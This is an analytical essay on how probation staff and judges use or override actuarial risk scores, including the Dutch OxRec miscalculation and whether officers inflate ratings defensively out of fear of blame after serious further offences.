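Judges differ in how well they override risk scores. In a study of 62 American judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but only some used it well enough to outperform the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of whether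 someone will commit an offence or miss court.

### Seven years of wrong scores in the Netherlands

None of these experiments gave probation officers deliberately false scores to see whether they noticed. The Dutch probation service came close to running such a test by accident. Since 2018 its staff have used OxRec, a tool developed at Oxford University that estimates the risk of reoffending within two years from 13 facts about a person. The Dutch justice inspectorate found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that the probation service's software had never calculated the scores correctly. The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison, given drug problems the wrong weight, and treated everyone as free of severe mental illness.

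The inspectorate ran computer simulations to compare the risk categories the software produced with those it should have produced. For general reoffending, about 21% of the categories were wrong (14% too low and 7% too high). For violent reoffending, about 6% were wrong. The simulations covered all possible combinations of answers, so the error rate among real people may differ.

Staff used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and their final judgement matched its result in 78% of cases. If they were as likely to agree with a wrong category as with a right one, they accepted a wrong one in about 16% of assessments, or some 7,000 a year. But if they had always chosen the category that the correct formula would have given, they would have matched the faulty software in about 79% of cases. The 78% rate is therefore consistent both with staff noticing none of the errors and with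 staff correcting almost all of them.

Staff are very unlikely to have corrected every error, since the faults in OxRec went unnoticed until the inspectorate examined the software in 2025. Staff could not see how much weight OxRec gave each answer, so they had no easy way to tell that a formula was wrong. A training podcast told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that if they thought someone was medium risk but OxRec rated them low, they could check whether the score was only a point or two below medium. Of the five staff members who spoke to the inspectorate, some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, saved them thinking and sometimes settled doubtful cases. Others said that they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could depart from OxRec's rating.

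The software showed staff the result immediately before they gave their final judgement. The inspectorate warns that this could anchor staff to the score, and says that nobody can now establish what they would have decided without it. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* also does not determine how much the wrong scores affected the advice courts received.

Researchers could still use the existing records to check whether staff noticed errors, by recalculating each score correctly and comparing how often staff agreed with right and wrong categories. If staff agreed with 78% of each, they were not detecting errors. If they agreed with 90% of the right categories and 33% of the wrong ones, the overall rate would still be 78%, but they would have been correcting most of the mistakes. The comparison would need to account for the swapped formulas affecting prisoners and other people differently.

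The inspectorate also criticised OxRec for relying on old data about Swedish prisoners. Seena Fazel, one of the tool's developers, told NL Times (2026) that the model had been revised and adapted for Dutch prisons and probation. According to the inspectorate, that revision lowered everyone's score in the same way but kept the weights from Sweden. This dispute is about the tool's design and does not affect the finding that the software used the wrong formulas.

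The Dutch justice ministry plans to resume using OxRec once all the improvements are in place. The new software could require staff to record their own judgement before it shows the score, which would give researchers evidence they now lack. That judgement might still be biased, though, if an officer has already read an alarming but irrelevant detail. Oberlader and Verschuere (2024), in *Bias is persistent*, found that presenting case information in a set sequence did not protect criminal risk assessments from contextual bias.

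## Whether staff raise risk levels to protect themselves

When staff change a risk level they usually raise it, as in 94% of the overrides in Ontario. One explanation is that caution distorts ratings more than automation bias, which would lead staff to leave scores unchanged. Managers, inspectors and the press may blame staff for giving a low rating to someone who then commits a serious offence, but few people notice a high rating for someone who would never have offended.

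### What each mistake costs the officer

Suppose a probation service thinks that giving a medium rating to someone who then commits a serious offence is 30 times as bad as giving a high rating to someone who would not have offended. It should rate people high if their risk is above about 3.2%, where the expected harm from either rating is equal. An officer may weigh the same mistakes differently. Suppose she counts 90% of the harm from a missed offence, because people blame her for it, but only 10% of the harm from an unnecessary high rating, because the restrictions fall on someone else. The table shows the expected harms for a man with a 1% risk.

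| | Cost of rating him medium | Cost of rating him high | Cheaper rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 0.01 × 30 = 0.30 | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | Medium |
| Officer | 0.01 × 27 = 0.27 | 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.10 | High |

The officer rates him high because her own threshold is about 0.4%. She has not misjudged his risk, and may think the 1% figure is exactly right.

This calculation assumes that a high rating protects her from all blame, which is doubtful. In England and Wales a serious offence can lead to a formal review whatever the earlier rating was. Russell Webster, who writes about criminal justice, reports that inspectors checked 86 such reviews from the year to April 2023, and that in 44% of them staff had already rated the person high. A high rating also gives the officer more work, and so more tasks that a reviewer could find undone. "It's relentless", a study by Phillips, Westaby and Fowler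 that Webster also summarises, draws on interviews with 17 probation officers about working mainly with high-risk people.

The officer might still take two-thirds of the blame if a man she had rated high went on to offend, and the extra work might raise her share of the burden of an unnecessary high rating from 10% to 30%. Her threshold for a high rating would then be 3.2%, the same as the service's. Fear of blame inflates ratings only if staff believe that the protection they get from a high rating outweighs the burden it puts on them.

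### Defensible and defensive decisions

Probation services ask staff to make defensible decisions, which *Bias and error in risk assessment and management* (2021) describes as grounded in robust evidence, risk assessment tools and methods that research supports. A decision can remain defensible even if the person later offends, because its quality depends on what the assessor knew and did at the time. A defensive assessor, by contrast, settles on the safest rating first and then looks for evidence to support it.

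Two officers might both rate the same man as high risk. One has read a police report that he followed his former partner home last week, and explains why this makes an attack more likely. The other has learned nothing new but wants to protect herself because she remembers what happened to a colleague, so she cites an assault from 15 years ago that the score already includes. A researcher who counted ratings, or checked only that staff had recorded a reason, would miss this difference.

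The official advice could be misread. HMPPS quotes the criminologist Hazel Kemshall, who allows staff to be precautionary up to a point if they can show that this is reasonable and justified. She also reminds them that any decision may face public scrutiny or legal challenge. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Professor Hazel Kemshall* includes her advice: "You owe it to yourself to make the most defensible decision you can". This advice is sensible, but an anxious officer could take it as a reason to avoid low ratings.

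### What happens after a serious offence

A Serious Further Offence is a listed violent or sexual offence committed by someone who is on probation or whose supervision ended within the past 28 working days. According to Ball and Moore's *Serious Further Offence reviews* (2026), a review starts once the person has been charged and has appeared in court. Within ten working days, a reviewing manager writes a first report, which can lead to separate disciplinary proceedings. A full review includes interviews with the officer and the officer's manager, but does not examine what other agencies did.

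Fewer than 0.5% of people under supervision face such a charge. But for an officer who supervises 50 people, the chance that at least one of them does is up to 22% (1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup>), so the fear has some basis.

Ball and Moore surveyed 245 practitioners and managers, most of whom had direct experience of a serious further offence. Of these, 55% did not think staff involved in reviews got enough support, and 20% did. One reviewing manager said staff believe a notification can cost them their job. A senior manager could recall only one or two cases in ten years that had called for immediate suspension, so staff may overestimate how likely the worst outcome is. The review can still be painful. In *After a serious further offence* (2026), Dominey, Calder and Whitham use two small interview studies to describe damage to staff's emotional well-being, doubts about fairness, and a focus on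 the individual practitioner when wider failings were also to blame.

Public criticism often concerns a rating that was too low. Damien Bendall murdered his pregnant girlfriend and three children in 2021 while on probation for arson. *Stressed officers fear more fatal errors* (Pidd, 2023) reports that England's most senior probation officer told the inquest that inexperienced and unqualified staff had made a "fundamental error" in rating him a low risk to partners and children. AOL's *Nearly half of prisoners who commit serious crimes after release* reports that the chief inspector of probation said a high rating would have led to Jordan McSweeney's quicker recall to prison and could have prevented the murder he committed. In HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Probation in the news for all the wrong reasons* (2023), the then chief inspector says interviewers asked for a guarantee that the public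 was safe from similar cases.

All this shows staff have reason to fear blame, but not that the fear changes their ratings. Ball and Moore argue, from research on safety in other industries, that blame makes people hide mistakes. They did not compare the ratings of staff who feared blame with those of staff who did not. Bendall had a history of domestic violence, so an officer who raised his rating would have been correcting a mistake.

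### Signs of caution in the ratings

Maria Ansbro's *The Nuts and Bolts of Risk Assessment* (2010) looked at probation cases in which the actuarial and clinical assessments of a person's risk conflicted. Practitioners overrode low scores more readily than high ones.

Staff raise scores more readily than they lower them only if they act on a larger share of their doubts about low scores than about high ones. Suppose officers think 50 low scores are too low and raise 40 of them, and think 10 high scores are too high and lower 8. They have raised five times as many scores as they lowered, but they acted on 80% of their doubts in both directions. If they had lowered only 2 of the 10, they would have been much readier to raise scores than to lower them. Even that would not prove that they were protecting themselves, since their evidence against the low scores might have been stronger.

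Fitzgibbon and Green, in *Mentally Disordered Offenders*, are more explicit about motive. Between December 2004 and February 2005 they studied the use of OASys in a large metropolitan probation area. They identified 24 cases with signs of mental health problems, picked 10 at random, and compared each case file with its OASys assessment. They found that assessments were often "inaccurate and defensive", erring towards caution to protect the worker. A thorough reading of the file would have given a more accurate picture.

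The evidence for that motive is thin. Fitzgibbon and Green report no interviews with the officers, and they suggest that inexperience and a failure to explore the files may explain the poor assessments. Some of the omissions they describe would also have made people look safer. Officers left out domestic violence, harassment and obsessive behaviour, and in one case ignored that the original charge had been more serious than the conviction. An officer mainly concerned with self-protection would have had good reason to include these facts.

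*Risk Analysis and the New Practitioner* appears to describe the same pilot study in more detail, so it is not independent confirmation. One young man had severe depression and had attempted suicide. His officer concentrated on practical problems such as housing, left the depression out of OASys and did not notice that he was getting worse. The article says that the officer then "defensively inflated the risk estimation", and the man went to prison for six months for missing appointments. It links inflated ratings to inexperience, heavy workloads and frequent changes of officer, but calls its conclusions conjectural.

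For *A Risky Business*, Thornton, a deputy head of probation in the English Midlands, gave focus groups of practitioners in six places the same invented cases to assess. Their judgements differed, and Thornton found that practitioners consciously made defensive decisions because they feared getting it wrong. Since every group had the same information, private knowledge of the person cannot explain the differences. But Thornton also lists other influences, including middle managers, local practice and distrust of the tools. Focus groups can show that officers recognise defensive practice in themselves, but not how many real ratings it changes.

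*In defence of actuarialism*, a study of social workers, also found that practitioners' judgement raised risk levels above what actuarial calculations warranted. It attributes their risk aversion to fear of blame rather than to the tools. Social workers make different decisions from probation officers, but they have a similar incentive.

National figures are consistent with growing caution. *The Risk of Serious Harm of the prison and probation caseload*, an official statistical release, compared ratings in England and Wales in 2018 and 2022. The share of people rated low fell, and the shares at the higher levels rose. To check whether the caseload had become more serious, the statisticians looked separately at people convicted of two common violent offences and took account of known domestic violence. They thought this gave some assurance that changes in the caseload did not explain the pattern.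 They mentioned changes in guidance, management processes and norms as possible causes. The publicity over the Bendall and McSweeney reviews came in early 2023, too late to have contributed.

### Inspectors who see too little caution

In a set of reviews of serious further offences, HM Inspectorate of Probation found instead that practitioners were underestimating the risk of serious harm, and it warned of "optimism bias". In 64% of the cases, the risk rating before the further offence was low or medium. The Independent reported that, of the people who went on to murder, staff had rated only a quarter as high risk and none as very high risk.

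But these reviews include only people later charged with a serious offence, so they can reveal low ratings that proved wrong but not unnecessary high ones. Most people are rated low or medium, so these ratings would make up a large share of the reviewed cases even if staff rated people well. Suppose staff sort 100,000 people well. The 35,000 rated low have a 0.1% chance of a serious further offence, the 50,000 rated medium 0.4%, and the 15,000 rated high or very high 1%. People rated low or medium would then commit 235 of the 385 serious further offences (61%).

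The share of reviewed cases with a high rating rose from 33% to 44% in a year, according to Webster. Staff may have become better at recognising dangerous people, or they may simply have given more people high ratings. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to know how common high ratings were among similar people who did not offend.

Inspectors may still be right about individual cases, since they read the files and can see what staff overlooked. Staff in the same service can be both cautious and careless, even in the same assessment, as in Fitzgibbon and Green's files.

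### Knowledge and resources

Staff may raise risk levels because they know about harm that a score does not measure. HMPPS warns that a plea bargain can hide how serious an offence was, and that scores cannot include foreign convictions unknown to the British authorities. Suppose a man strangled his partner until she lost consciousness, but the prosecution accepted a guilty plea to common assault. His score reflects the lesser conviction, so an officer who has read the witness statement has good reason to raise his rating.

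The rules on evidence also favour upward changes. HMPPS tells staff not to rely only on a person's own word that their risk has fallen, but to take it seriously when someone reports behaviour that increases it. For example, an officer should look for confirmation when a woman says she has stopped drinking, but act if she says she has started again. This is reasonable because people under supervision gain from appearing safe, but even officers with no fear of blame would therefore raise levels more readily than they lower them.

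Staff may also raise risk levels to get resources. Until January 2026, *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance* warned staff against inflating risk, and the warning suggests that HMPPS thought they did so both from anxiety and to obtain resources. The current edition still asks staff choosing between medium and high whether they need more resources to manage the case. An officer who answers yes and chooses high may be trying to help the person, much like the Catalan validator who raised levels so that men could enter treatment.

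An officer's motives for raising a risk level are hard to separate in a single case. A high rating can bring a man more visits, which help him, protect his former partner and show that his officer took precautions. The officer may not know which of these reasons mattered most.

### Accepting high scores and raising low ones

Staff can show both caution and automation bias. Suppose a tool rates 800 people low and 200 high, and the files give good reason to doubt 40 of the low levels and 40 of the high ones. Staff raise the 40 doubtful low levels and leave all the high ones alone. This looks like deference because they agree with the tool in 96% of cases, but also like caution because every change is upward. The review does not help people whom the tool has wrongly rated high.

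Staff may have left the 40 doubtful high levels in place because they trusted the tool and did not check them, which is automation bias, or because they saw the problem but did not want to sign a lower level, which is defensive practice. The Catalan validator who kept a high self-harm level had evidently noticed that her team did not believe it, so a lack of checking does not explain her decision, though she may have had reasons other than fear.

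A service could distinguish automation bias from defensive practice by asking staff to record their own view of the risk before they see the score. An officer who fears blame might write "medium" and then accept a high score. If staff often raised their ratings to match high scores but did not lower them as often to match low ones, that would be good evidence of one-sided caution.

### Data that would separate the explanations

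To test whether staff raise risk levels to protect themselves or for other reasons, a service would need to record the original score, the officer's first view, the final level, and the reason for any difference. It should also record doubts that staff did not act on, which a list of overrides omits. Each explanation leads to different predictions about what these records would show.

| Reason for raising levels | When staff should do it more | What should happen to the people raised |
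|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | After a serious offence or harsh review nearby | No more harm than others with the same score |
| Knowledge the score lacks | When they receive new facts about the person | More harm of the kind the officer described |
| Access to resources | When a service requires a higher level | More use of that service, whatever their risk |

Researchers could test for fear of blame by comparing ratings before and after a serious further offence, both in the offices affected and in others. Suppose the share of people with medium scores who were given high ratings rose from 12% to 18% in affected offices and from 12% to 13% elsewhere. The extra 5 percentage points would suggest that the offence had changed how staff rated people, but staff might have learned something useful from it. If the review of the offence had criticised an office for missing domestic abuse, and the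 additional high ratings went to people with a history of it, learning would be a plausible explanation. If they went to people with no such history, fear would be more likely.

Researchers could test whether staff raise risk levels to get people resources by studying a change in eligibility. If a treatment programme previously limited to people rated high opened to those rated medium, and high ratings immediately fell among people who needed the programme, staff had probably given some of the earlier high ratings to get people in.

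The outcomes must include the harm that staff say they are worried about. A study that counts only convictions could wrongly find that officers raised risk levels for no reason, so it should also use police call-outs and reports from victims, and allow for the effects of closer supervision. Researchers should also follow people whose high scores staff doubted but left unchanged. If these people caused much less harm than others with the same scores, staff were right to doubt the scores, and their caution kept people under unnecessary restrictions.
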